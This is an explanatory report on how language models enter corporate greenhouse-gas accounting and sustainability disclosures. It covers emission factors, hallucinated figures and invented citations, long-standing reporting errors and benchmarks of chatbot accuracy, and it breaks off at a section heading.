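# Risks of language models generating corporate emissions and sustainability disclosures

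## How a company's emissions figure is made and where a language model enters

A corporate emissions disclosure is a company's published account of the greenhouse gases its business causes. Most of these disclosures were long voluntary, but that is changing. In 2025, thousands of companies published statements under the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, according to PwC's *Global Sustainability Reporting Survey 2025* (2025). By July 2026, 35 countries and other jurisdictions had agreed to adopt the rules of the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes global standards for disclosure to investors, according to Tincello's *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains* (2026). The rules are binding in some of these jurisdictions and optional in others.

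Companies now use language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to written requests, for part of their emissions reporting. A language model can read an invoice, fill in a missing number and write up the result in fluent prose. It can also invent a number or its source, produce an estimate that nobody can retrace, or make the company look more environmentally sound than the facts justify (greenwashing).

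### The calculation

A company seldom measures its greenhouse gases at the chimney. Usually it takes activity data, meaning the amount of something it did or bought, and multiplies them by an emission factor, the greenhouse gas that one unit of that activity emits. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, or GHG Protocol, is the group whose accounting standards most companies follow, and the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula as

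*emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential*

Global warming potential is the warming effect of a gas over 100 years relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as a little under 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Converting every gas to one unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), lets a company add them up. Many published emission factors already include this conversion, so the company only has to multiply the amount of an activity by its factor. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 factor for petrol is 8.78 kg of CO2 per gallon, so a fleet that burns 10,000 gallons emits 87.8 tonnes. The company does this for each activity and sums the results.

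The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in the value chain, from the production of purchased materials to the use of sold products. The Scope 2 rules are under revision, and the new standard should appear in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

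Even this requires some judgement. Suppose a company owns 40% of a factory that another firm runs. The company counts 40% of the factory's direct emissions in its Scope 1 if it accounts by equity share, and none if it accounts by control. The GHG Protocol permits both methods, provided the company applies its choice consistently.

Scope 3 accounts for most of a company's emissions, and the company has the least information about them. EcoVadis, which rates suppliers on sustainability, estimated in a 2026 report cited by Tincello that a company's upstream supply-chain emissions average 27 times its operational emissions.

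### Where the factors come from

Emission factors for fuel and electricity are easy to find. The US and UK governments publish tables for company reporting, the International Energy Agency has annual electricity factors for every country, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps a database. Factors for materials and products are harder to find. They usually come from a life cycle assessment, a study that adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw material to disposal. The greenhouse gas part of the assessment, measured in CO2e, is called the product carbon footprint. Databases hold thousands of these results. A company that buys a material generally needs the "cradle to gate" part, which covers the life cycle up to the point where the producer sells the material.

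A company that knows only what it paid for something can make a spend-based estimate by multiplying the amount by an average emissions factor for the economic sector. These factors come from models that divide a nation's emissions among its industries according to the flow of money between them. The GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2023) gives the example of a model that assigns 1,520 tonnes of CO2e to every $1 million of revenue at paper mills. A firm that spends $200,000 on paper would then report 304 tonnes. The method covers the whole economy and takes little effort, but it applies the same factor to cheap and expensive products in a sector, so a firm that pays twice as much for low-carbon paper reports twice the emissions.

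The guidance ranks four methods for purchased goods, from the closest fit to the actual supplier to the loosest: the supplier's own product-level figure, a hybrid of supplier data and averages, the quantity bought times an industry-average factor, and the spend-based estimate. The first method requires primary data, measured at the company or supplier concerned, which few companies have. Tincello reported that 4% of the more than 56,000 companies in EcoVadis's network used primary supplier data for Scope 3.

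Everyone else has to choose among average emission factors, and the GHG Protocol has criteria for the choice. A factor should match the activity in technology, time and geography, and come from complete and reliable data. For technology, a factor scores highest if its data come from the same technology as the activity and lowest if the technology is unknown.

### A worked example

Suppose a company buys 500 tonnes of steel from a mill that smelts iron ore in a blast furnace. The numbers here are illustrative. At an emission factor of 2.0 kg of CO2e per kilogram of steel, the purchase accounts for 1,000 tonnes of CO2e. But suppose the employee who prepares the figures doesn't have the factor and asks a language model, which supplies 0.7, a factor typical of recycled steel. The company then reports 350 tonnes.

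Nothing in the report shows the error. The unit and arithmetic are right, and 0.7 is a plausible factor for steel. The GHG Protocol requires companies to describe the types and sources of their data and factors, but a phrase such as "industry-average factors for purchased materials" would describe 0.7 as accurately as 2.0. In practice, the report also includes the 350 tonnes only as part of a total for purchased goods, which may combine thousands of purchases.

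Real emission factors vary just as widely. The steel industry association worldsteel published the following averages for 2024 in *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025). The last column applies them to the 500 tonnes.

| Production route | CO2 only, tonnes per tonne of steel | CO2e including mining, tonnes per tonne of steel | 500 tonnes of steel, tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 2.34 | 2.66 | 1,330 |
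| Electric furnace, iron reduced without melting | 1.47 | 1.66 | 830 |
| Electric furnace, mostly scrap | 0.69 | 0.71 | 355 |
| Global average | 1.92 | 2.18 | 1,090 |

On these figures the mistake would be larger than in the illustration, giving 355 tonnes instead of 1,330. The table also shows how much the result depends on a detail that an invoice may leave out. "Steel" has at least four defensible factors, and even blast-furnace steel has two, depending mainly on whether one counts the methane and nitrous oxide from mining.

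### Why a model supplies a number it has not learned

A false factor like this is usually called a hallucination, meaning model output that states as fact something false or unsupported by its source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. They imagine a test set, half of it valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

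*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ*

The last two terms are usually small, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one, and because pretraining tends to remove the miscalibration that δ measures. If the model cannot tell a person's true birthday from a random date, it misclassifies nearly half the test set, and almost every birthday it writes will be wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Facts that follow no pattern have to be memorized, and a fact that appears only once in the training text is hard to memorize. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

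The second stage ought to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests developers use to evaluate models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a number scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. In one trial, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

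The same account applies to emission factors, though the paper's own examples are birthdays and dissertation titles. The factor for petrol appears in thousands of documents, so a model should be able to reproduce it. The factor for one grade of steel from one country in one year may appear in only one database, possibly behind a paywall. Invented factors are also harder to catch than invented birthdays because factors follow some pattern. Making a kilogram of most steel emits between half a kilogram and three kilograms of CO2e, and a model that has learned this pattern will guess within that range. Its answer will look right and be closer to the truth than a random date would be. The theory gives a reason to expect invented factors, but tests on factors themselves are needed to show how often they occur.

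### From the invoice to the published text

The factor is only one of several points between the steel purchase and the report where a model can enter.

The work begins with invoices, delivery notes, utility bills and suppliers' own sustainability reports. A model can extract the quantities from these far faster than a clerk. Western Digital, which makes data storage, ran a pilot in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a chain of tasks on its own) handled emails to and from its suppliers. Tincello reported that the company tripled the share of measured data from its biggest suppliers and cut the collection time from about six months to four weeks. She gives no error rate for the data. The typical failure at this stage is that the model misreads a document, taking a US short ton (907 kg) for a tonne, last year's column for this year's, or a supplier's company-wide emissions for those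 of the product on the invoice. The last mistake is easy to make because suppliers offer data at every level from the single product to the whole corporation, and the GHG Protocol advises companies to seek the most specific data they can get.

Some documents will be missing, and it is legitimate to estimate the amounts they would have shown. The GHG Protocol's guidance describes a company with data for 80 of its 100 factories. The company groups the factories by type or location, works out the emissions per unit of output in each group, and applies that ratio to the factories without data. A language model can do the same, but it can also simply write down a likely amount. If the March delivery note for steel is missing, for example, the model may enter 40 tonnes because that looks reasonable next to the other months, and the ledger then mixes this guess with amounts measured on a weighbridge.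 Estimates do little harm if they are labelled, and the typical failure is to leave the label off.

At the next step the model either recalls a factor from its training or selects one from a source that it consults. The invented 0.7 is an example of recall, and a model may also invent a reference for such a number. Selection relies on retrieval, in which the model looks up documents or database entries and answers from them instead of from memory. A retrieved factor at least exists, and a person can find the row it came from, but the model can still pick the wrong row. A search for "steel" returns every production route, while the invoice may list only "hot-rolled coil" without the route. Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis covers models that search as well as those that answer without searching, so retrieval reduces the problem but does not remove it.

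The next step is the arithmetic. The strongest current models rarely get 500 × 2.0 wrong, and they can write a short program to do the calculation. They more often make mistakes in setting it up. Confusing kilograms with tonnes makes the result wrong by a factor of a thousand. Multiplying an emission factor that is already in CO2e by global warming potential inflates the figure for every gas except carbon dioxide. A less obvious mistake is counting some fuel emissions twice. Scope 1 calls for a combustion factor, which covers only burning the fuel, while the emissions from extracting and transporting it belong in Scope 3. If a model uses a life cycle factor for Scope 1 and then fills in Scope 3 as well, it counts the extraction and transport emissions twice.

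Last, the model may write the text. *Harnessing AI in Sustainability*, by the sustainability business network BSR, describes a company whose sustainability team uses AI to draft its report to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies by questionnaire. The AI works from structured information that the company's specialists provide. Many teams told BSR that research and first drafts, which once took weeks, now take hours or minutes. The typical failure here is greenwashing, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a company buys the same steel from the same mill two years in a row, but its figure for that steel is 1,000 tonnes of emissions in the first year and 350 in the second. A model asked to summarise progress will naturally write that emissions from purchased steel fell by 65%, which follows from the figures but is false because the steel was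 the same.

This error can go uncorrected under the accounting rules. The GHG Protocol requires a company to recalculate emissions for its base year, the earlier year against which it measures progress, if its figures change significantly because it has found better emission factors. No recalculation is required when a factor changes because the technology changed, since the emissions really did change. A mistaken 0.7 looks like a switch to recycled steel, so a company that takes it for one leaves its base year alone and reports a cut in emissions that didn't happen.

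The World Economic Forum's *How AI can transform sustainability reporting* (2025), a largely favourable overview, warns that without human oversight AI can amplify errors and obscure context. That oversight depends on an audit trail, a record that lets someone else trace a reported figure back to its data, factor and calculation. For the steel, the trail would consist of the invoice, the factor with its table, row and year, and the multiplication. With that record, a reviewer who knows steel would quickly spot the 0.7. A number copied from a chat window has no such trail, and even a saved conversation shows only that the model produced the number.

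The formal version of the check is assurance, in which an independent practitioner gives a conclusion on the report. Limited assurance involves less work and gives a weaker conclusion than reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit. For both, the practitioner looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large or important enough to affect a reader's decisions. The 650 missing tonnes could well be material for a small machine shop but would be negligible for a carmaker. Tincello reported that from mid-December 2026, under the new global assurance standard ISSA 5000, auditors will ask how a company's AI-generated numbers were produced.

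### How widely companies use AI for this work

PwC surveyed 496 executives and senior professionals in June and July 2025, all at companies that report or plan to report under the European or the international standards. The share using AI for sustainability reporting was 28%, up from 11% a year earlier. The most common uses were drafting or summarising disclosures, identifying risks and opportunities, and collecting and validating data. For each use, many more companies were exploring or piloting AI than were using it routinely.

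*State of Sustainable Business 2026* (BSR and GlobeScan, 2026), a newer survey of 124 sustainability professionals conducted in April and May 2026, gives higher figures. Half said that their companies use AI for sustainability reporting and disclosures, and 31% that they use it to estimate or track emissions or to improve the data. Only 13% reported no use of AI for sustainability. It is fairly clear that use is growing, but the two surveys can't show whether it grew from 28% to 50% in under a year, because they sampled different companies. Two thirds of PwC's companies had their headquarters in Western Europe, and most had revenues below $10 billion. The later respondents all worked at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, nearly half of those companies were North American, and many respondents came from BSR's own membership.

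BSR and GlobeScan also conclude that companies are adopting AI faster than they are setting up governance for it, because only one in three has formal governance in place. But their question was about managing the environmental and social impacts of AI, so the answers don't show how many companies check what a model contributes to their disclosures.

The best hint of how sustainability teams use AI comes from Assemble's *The State of AI in ESG & Sustainability* (2026), a small survey of 66 sustainability leaders in the first quarter of 2026. Among them, 57% said their teams use public chatbots such as ChatGPT every day, while 23% said they trust such tools. Some 80% worried about inaccurate or hallucinated output, the highest rate among the 11 business functions Assemble compared. Assemble interprets this as informal use getting ahead of standards and review. Still, the leaders did not describe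 their work as dependent on AI. Only 17% expected moderate or worse disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, and 6% thought it would automate 40% or more of their work within two years.

Tincello stated in December 2026 that companies are handing much of climate reporting to AI agents, which goes further than the surveys support. Her named sources are executives at EcoVadis and SAP, which sell services and software for this kind of work, and one at Western Digital, which was running a pilot. Agents may well have spread since the latest survey closed in May 2026.

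None of these surveys measured how much of the published text a model wrote, and nobody appears to have published such an estimate for sustainability reports. The closest measurement is for corporate press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined releases on three distribution platforms and found a marked rise in AI-modified text about two quarters after the launch of ChatGPT. The rise was steepest on Newswire, where the estimated share peaked at over 25% by late 2023. This figure is suggestive because the same communications departments often produce both press releases and sustainability reports, but it is three years old, and more people work on a sustainability report before it is published.

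## Errors and unverifiable estimates in carbon reports without AI

Companies published wrong emissions figures long before they could use language models, and any judgement of AI's errors has to start from that record. The largest gap researchers have measured so far comes from spend-based estimates.

### American factors for goods made elsewhere

Many companies take their spend-based factors from a model of the US economy alone, which treats every supplier as American. Davis, Dumit and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of multiregional accounting for corporate carbon emissions*, estimated what this assumption leaves out of the figures for purchased goods and services. They used two versions of the same model to estimate the supply-chain emissions of the 5,450 companies that had reported their revenues to CDP in 2023. One version covers 65 countries and a "rest of the world" region, each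 with 400 industries, and the trade among them. The other keeps the 400 industries but treats all imports as if they were made in the US.

Both versions calculate the factors in the same way:

*M = B (I − A)⁻¹*

A gives the cents of input each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar of output. B gives each industry's direct greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse accounts for the industry itself, its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. M is the resulting emission factor per dollar. The American version has one entry for steel, while the multiregional version has separate entries for American and Chinese steel.

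In an invented example, a company spends $1 million on steel brackets. An American bracket factory emits 0.1 kg of CO2e per dollar of sales and spends 30 cents of each dollar on American steel, which carries 0.8 kg per dollar. The emission factor is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34 kg per dollar, so the company reports 340 tonnes. If the brackets actually came from a Chinese factory that emits 0.2 kg per dollar and spends the same share on steel at 2.0 kg per dollar, the factor should have been 0.8 and the figure 800 tonnes. If they came from an American factory that gets half its steel from China, the right figure is 520 tonnes.

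Across all 5,450 companies, Davis and colleagues got 12.2 billion tonnes with the American version and 14.1 billion with the multiregional one. They give the gap as 2.0 billion tonnes because of rounding. That is roughly the annual emissions of Russia or India, according to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them*. The comparison with India is loose, since India now emits about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The gap is about 16% of the American estimate. The study's figure of about 10% is the gap as a share of all the emissions the companies reported to CDP.

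The gap varies widely. Makers of structural products had 71.3% more upstream emissions under the multiregional model, makers of electronic components 39.3% more, and plastics manufacturers only 1.2% more. China accounted for 973 million tonnes of the difference. The American factors were higher in 29 of the 400 industries, and they also overstated emissions in countries with cleaner electricity, such as France and Brazil.

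The choice of model can even reverse the estimated trend. For some Indian industries, the multiregional model shows emissions per dollar rising between 2010 and 2020, while the American model shows them falling. A company that bought from those industries and used the American factors could report progress while its suppliers' emissions per dollar rose.

The 2 billion tonnes is the difference between two hypothetical cases, one in which all 5,450 companies use the American model and one in which they all use the multiregional model. It doesn't measure what companies actually left out of their reports, since many report no figure for purchased goods and some already use a multiregional model. The total also counts some emissions several times, because the same tonne of steel can appear in the supply chains of several companies. The main Chinese data are from 2014 and 2015, so the gap for China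 may have changed since. Several of the researchers also work for Watershed, a carbon accounting company that developed the multiregional model, and Davis chairs its science advisory board. The total is much less certain than the mechanism, but none of these problems casts doubt on the direction of the error for an American company that imports a lot of metal or electronics.

### Why outsiders can seldom check a Scope 3 figure

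To redo one of these calculations, a reader would first have to know which model the company used. Davis and colleagues found that 2,800 of the 4,446 companies that reported emissions from purchased goods to CDP in 2023 used a spend-based approach. Only 624 of the 2,800 said what type of model they had used, and 75% of those named a single-region model.

Knowing the calculation model would only let the reader check the arithmetic. A sector average doesn't describe any particular supplier, so a supplier's true emissions could be half or double the estimate even if the calculation is correct. Letmathe (2026) points out in *Verifiable Carbon Accounting* that greenhouse gases disperse into the atmosphere once released and can't then be traced to the emitter, so nobody can go back and measure them. An auditor can't check last year's emissions the way they would count a company's steel in a warehouse.

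That leaves the suppliers' own data, which few companies have. The 4% figure that Tincello reported comes from a September 2026 report by EcoVadis and the consultancy Kearney. According to Wright (2026), in *Unreliable supplier data may cause companies to underestimate supply chain emissions*, most of the other companies either rely on industry averages or don't report Scope 3 at all, and those with unreliable data may be underestimating their Scope 3 emissions by up to three times. EcoVadis sells supplier ratings and is promoting its own scale for grading carbon data as a global standard, so it benefits when buyers worry about data quality. I trust the 4% more than the "three times", because the first is a count of what companies do and the second depends on an estimate of the true emissions. All the companies in the count have been through an EcoVadis assessment, and companies that nobody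 has rated probably use supplier data even less.

Suppliers' answers may also be unreliable. EcoVadis' *80% of Tier 1 Suppliers Have No Process for Managing Sustainability Risks*, which covers sustainability in general, reports that 42% of companies rely on unverified questionnaires and 20% carry out on-site audits.

Two competent analysts with perfect access to the same factory can still reach different emissions estimates. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) says that life cycle assessment "lacks a well-defined ground truth" and gives the example of bioenergy, for which published estimates run from −56 to 163 g of CO2e per megajoule. That range comes from *Challenge clusters facing LCA in environmental decision-making* (McManus, Taylor and colleagues, 2015), which took it from a statistical review of studies of ethanol made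 from woody and grassy plant material. Petrol comes to roughly 90 g on the same scale, so the estimates range from a net removal of greenhouse gas to emissions much higher than petrol's. An estimate can be negative if, for example, the analyst credits the fuel with carbon that the crop stores in the soil.

Part of that range is real, because the studies cover different plants grown in different places. The effect of the analyst's choices is clearer where the product stays the same. A British wheat ethanol plant also makes animal feed, so the analyst has to divide the emissions between the two. McManus and colleagues cite a study that got 51 g per megajoule when it divided them by energy content, 64 g when it divided them by price, and 68 g when it instead subtracted the emissions of the feed that the by-product replaces. For electricity from rapeseed, the saving over the reference case was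 16% under one rule and 60% under another. The international standards for life cycle assessment allow all of this, because they leave such choices largely to the practitioner.

Results also depend on which calculator a company uses. McManus and colleagues report that biofuel producers could improve their calculated result by 20–35% by switching between two tools with different emission factors, without changing anything in production. A company can therefore make itself look greener without reporting any false numbers.

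### Mistakes, omissions and restatements

Some errors are easier to establish because the company's own figures contradict each other. Intelligize's *Shaky Accounting Calls Corporate Emissions Data Into Question* describes a study of ten years of CDP data in which about 30% of companies had mismatched figures. Imperial Oil reported 10.7 million tons of Scope 1 emissions for 2014, but the amounts for its business lines added up to 50.7 million. The one-digit difference looks like a typing error, though nobody seems to have noticed it at the time. ExxonMobil's 2016 total was 8 million tons lower than the sum of its figures for each gas. Small mismatches are normal, and CDP accepts a variance of 5 percentage points, according to Accounting Today's *Corporate greenhouse gas numbers don’t always add up*. The researchers found no anomalies at some oil companies, including TotalEnergies.

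Outdated conversion factors cause a less visible error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has raised the global warming potential of methane over the years. A company that leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane from a gas field reports 25,000 tonnes of CO2e with the panel's 2007 value and 29,800 with the 2021 value. The peer-reviewed *Lack of harmonisation of greenhouse gases reporting standards* found that only about 20% of companies in its CDP sample used the latest value. If all of them had used it, their reported Scope 1 methane emissions would have been 170 million tonnes of CO2e higher over the period studied, or about 12%.

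Some companies also leave emissions out of their reports. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* cites research on French companies that gave lower totals in their own reports than they gave to CDP because they left out some or all of their Scope 3 emissions. Gipper, Sampson and Shi found that underreporting was strongest in firms with complicated subsidiary structures and in firms that rely more on estimated than on measured emissions.

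The best evidence of how often companies get their emissions totals wrong comes from their own later corrections. Lauren Cohen, Ethan Rouen and Kunal Sachdeva compared the reports of 724 S&P 500 firms from 2010 to 2024 in a study published in *Nature Climate Change*. Companies later altered 58% of the estimates, usually upward, according to Harvey (2025), *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*. The abstract of an earlier version, *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, reports that the understated tonnes came to more than twice the overstated ones. In a still earlier draft covering 276 firms, Cohen and Rouen (2025) put the gross understatement over a decade at 265 million tons.

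Some revisions are base-year recalculations that the GHG Protocol requires, rather than corrections of mistakes. For example, a company that buys another firm may have to add that firm's past emissions to its own. The accounting firm Deloitte analysed British restatements and found that 44% related to changes of method and 29% to errors in the first disclosure, according to FM magazine's *Sustainability disclosures*. The American researchers, however, found that neither changes of method nor assurance explained which figures companies revised.

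Random errors should overstate emissions about as often as they understate them, but the misstatements are more often understatements. Cohen and Rouen concluded that at least some of the misstatements "are not errors", meaning that companies may have understated their emissions on purpose. Companies may also find boilers and sites they had missed as their accounting improves, which would raise their totals. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published figures. Either way, they should expect the first figure in a new emissions report to be too low more often than too high.

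### Proposals to pass measured emissions along the supply chain

Some accounting researchers want to replace estimated Scope 3 figures with measured ones. In the best-known system, which Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed in 2021, each company measures only its own direct emissions, adds the emissions that came with its purchases, and passes the total on to its customers along with its products. For example, if a steel mill takes over 50 tonnes of CO2e with its iron ore and emits 950 tonnes itself, a customer who buys a tenth of the steel takes over 100 tonnes. Companies then don't need sector averages or guesses about the emissions of distant suppliers.

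A false Scope 1 figure carries over into the reported emissions of every later product. Letmathe proposes to catch such errors by also recording "inherent emissions", the greenhouse gas that a material would release if someone burned it or processed it chemically. An auditor can check these by weighing the material. If a plant bought 100 tonnes of coal, has 10 tonnes left and each tonne releases 2.7 tonnes of CO2 when burned, it should have emitted about 243 tonnes. A report of 150 tonnes would fail the check.

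Both proposals need suppliers to take part. Davis told Stanford that there is "little prospect" of getting detailed supplier data without much stricter regulation than anyone is now considering, so he still thinks it is worth improving the averages. The Environmental Protection Agency closed down the US government's model in August 2025. Davis and that model's creator are merging it with Watershed's into a free model, which they planned to release in late 2026.

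### How AI inherits these errors

An AI estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to match current practice. If the multiregional model is right, the American factors underestimate an electronic components maker's upstream emissions by 28%, so a language model's estimate that was within 20% would be an improvement.

Sellers of AI tools already make this argument. Portfolio Adviser's *Carbon accounting models overestimate Scope 3 emissions by up to 2,480%* reports that Carbon Responsible, a British firm, compared spend-based estimates with those of its AI engine for a sample of FTSE 100 companies and claims to have improved precision by 97%. The 2,480% is the upper limit of the overestimates, whereas Davis and colleagues mostly found underestimates. The firm used verified 2023 emissions data as its benchmark, but verified Scope 3 figures are still mostly estimates. A tool that reproduces them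 has matched what companies reported, which may differ a good deal from what they and their suppliers emitted.

AI tools also inherit errors from the data they use. *Supply chain emission estimation using large language models* (2023) proposes a system that combines a language model with spend-based factors. If those factors describe only the US economy, the system will understate emissions from Chinese electronics even if the language model makes no mistakes. The paper also describes earlier machine-learning models that predict a company's Scope 3 emissions from its financial statements and its Scope 1 and 2 figures. Such models are trained on data from companies that chose to disclose, and Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026), in *Corporate Omissions*, found that American firms with higher emissions are less likely to disclose. Correcting for this raised their estimate of average Scope 1 emissions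 by 15–19%. Commercial data providers don't seem to update their databases when companies revise their figures, so a model may well be trained on numbers that the companies have since withdrawn.

The remaining problem is how to score a model's answers. If a test's reference value for wheat ethanol is 51 g and a model answers 64, the test records a 25% error, although an analyst who followed the standards could have got either number. Donaldson and colleagues warn that numerical benchmarks can penalise correct answers in this way, especially for products that only a few studies cover. Newer datasets have the same problem. *Scope3Trace* (2026), a collection of Scope 3 data from company reports and buildings, describes its building-level values as "structured approximations rather than ground-truth measurements".

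Some parts of an estimate do have a right answer, however. A reviewer can check whether a cited source exists, whether a factor matches its row in the database, and whether a total equals the sum of its parts. These checks can show that a model is wrong even when no one knows the true emissions.

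## Invented sources and wrong answers in an expert test of chatbots

Donaldson and colleagues tested language models by checking whether the sources the models cited exist, one of the few questions about an emissions estimate that has a definite answer. In their 2025 benchmark, which came out of a United Nations Environment Programme working group on AI and life cycle assessment, experienced practitioners graded what general-purpose models wrote about the field.

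The researchers tested eleven models on 22 short tasks. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and two of Meta's Llama 4 models. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions, and others asked for a summary or for citations to support a statement. The models had no search tool, database or background documents, so they answered from memory. An employee who types a question into a chatbot and copies the reply may also be relying on an answer from the model's memory.

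Seventeen practitioners then reviewed the answers. The researchers asked for at least five years of experience in life cycle assessment but did not verify it. Reviewers saw the task and the answer but not the name of the model. This mattered because one researcher works for Amazon, whose Nova Premier was among the models. Each reviewer first decided whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, then marked the citations and graded accuracy and explanation on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (expert or better than human). The analysis covers 168 reviews.

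### What the reviewers found wrong

Reviewers found something inaccurate or misleading in 37.2% of the answers. The rate was 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Llama 4 models, 55.5% for Google's small Gemma 3 and 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy grades were better than one might expect from these rates, ranging from 2.1 to 2.8 on a scale where 2 means "average" and 3 means "good". An answer can be good overall and still be counted as inaccurate or misleading because of one false statement. Some reviewers in the trial round also said they might mark an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or formatting. Elsewhere in the paper, Donaldson and colleagues write that about one in five answers contained factual errors, but they don't explain how that fits with the 37.2%.

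The ranking of the models is much less reliable than the overall rate, because each model had only about 15 reviews. The published averages imply that Gemma 3 had 9 and DeepSeek-R1 had 16. DeepSeek-R1's result, the worst, therefore amounts to 10 bad answers out of 16, and Gemini's 25% is 3 out of 12. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 39–82% for DeepSeek-R1 and 9–53% for Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 was also at a disadvantage because the review page ran its long preliminary reasoning together with its answer, which confused the reviewers.

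Few answers had more than one reviewer, so the researchers couldn't measure how often two practitioners would agree. They checked whether individual reviewers consistently graded high or low and found no such tendency. The headline rate of 37.2% seems to include some reviews that the researchers excluded from the rest of the analysis. No whole number of answers out of 168 gives that percentage, but 73 out of 196 does, and a chart in the paper's appendix shows 196 responses. With or without those reviews, the models, working from memory, got something wrong in about a third of their answers or slightly more.

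### Counting the invented citations

For the tasks that asked for sources, reviewers colour-coded each citation as real and relevant, real but irrelevant, non-existent, or real but inaccessible to them. The researchers then calculated the share of bad citations in each answer and averaged these shares for each model. Their printed formula counts the correct citations instead, which must be a mistake. Averaging over answers gives more weight to citations in answers that contain few of them. If a model cites one invented source in one answer and nine real ones in another, its rate is 50%, although only one citation in ten is invented.

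Some models had invented-citation rates of up to 40%, but reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models. Larger models generally did better, which fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, since a larger model can memorise more rare facts.

But a clean record over a few citations doesn't show that a model never invents any. Donaldson and colleagues reason that if a model invents a fraction *H* of its citations, a test needs at least 1/*H* citations to be likely to catch one, so they can only put the rate for the clean models below about 10%. That limit is too optimistic if it rests on about ten citations per model, as their reasoning implies. A model that invents one citation in ten has a 35% chance of producing ten real ones in a row. With 95% confidence, ten clean citations rule out only rates above about 26%, and ruling out 10% takes 29.

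### Newer models and models that can search

All eleven models date from early 2025 or before, and much larger tests have followed. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, again without search, and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In climate and environmental science it was 41.8%. The two Llama 4 models, which had been among the best in the practitioners' reviews, had no confirmed match for 33.5% and 49.4% of their citations, so a model can evidently write answers that experts like and still be bad at references.

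Naser estimates that 58.3% of these failures were probably real papers with some details wrong, while 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. With a looser matching rule, the failure rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references and found a wider range, from 14% to 95%.

Naser also found that every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent references instead of classic ones, and companies usually need recent emission factors. When the prompt didn't ask for references, no model gave a formal citation in any of 3,030 answers. An employee who wants to leave an audit trail will ask for a source, and that request can lead the model to invent one.

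Newer models are not always better. Between two generations of small OpenAI models, Naser's rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4%, but between two generations of Anthropic's Haiku it rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on the names of software packages. Anyone can look up a package name in a register, as they can an emission factor. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names, so the best of them only matched the best model of 2024. The test didn't cover the developers' strongest models, which may well do better.

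Search helps, but models that use it still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. They found that 3–13% of the links were invented, though this could include real pages that had gone offline without being archived. The rate was 10.7% for agents that write long research reports and 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3% were invented, or about 15 in each report. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, so a high rate isn't inherent in long reports.

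Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged as broken. The tool tests only whether a page exists, not whether it contains the number the model attributed to it.

There is less evidence on wrong answers than on wrong sources. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on calculation problems, mostly from textbooks. The strong models still performed well when the researchers changed the numbers or the wording. The remaining failures came more from applying knowledge inconsistently than from lacking it. A model that has learned the emission factor for diesel can therefore still calculate the wrong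 total.

### Do models know emission factors?

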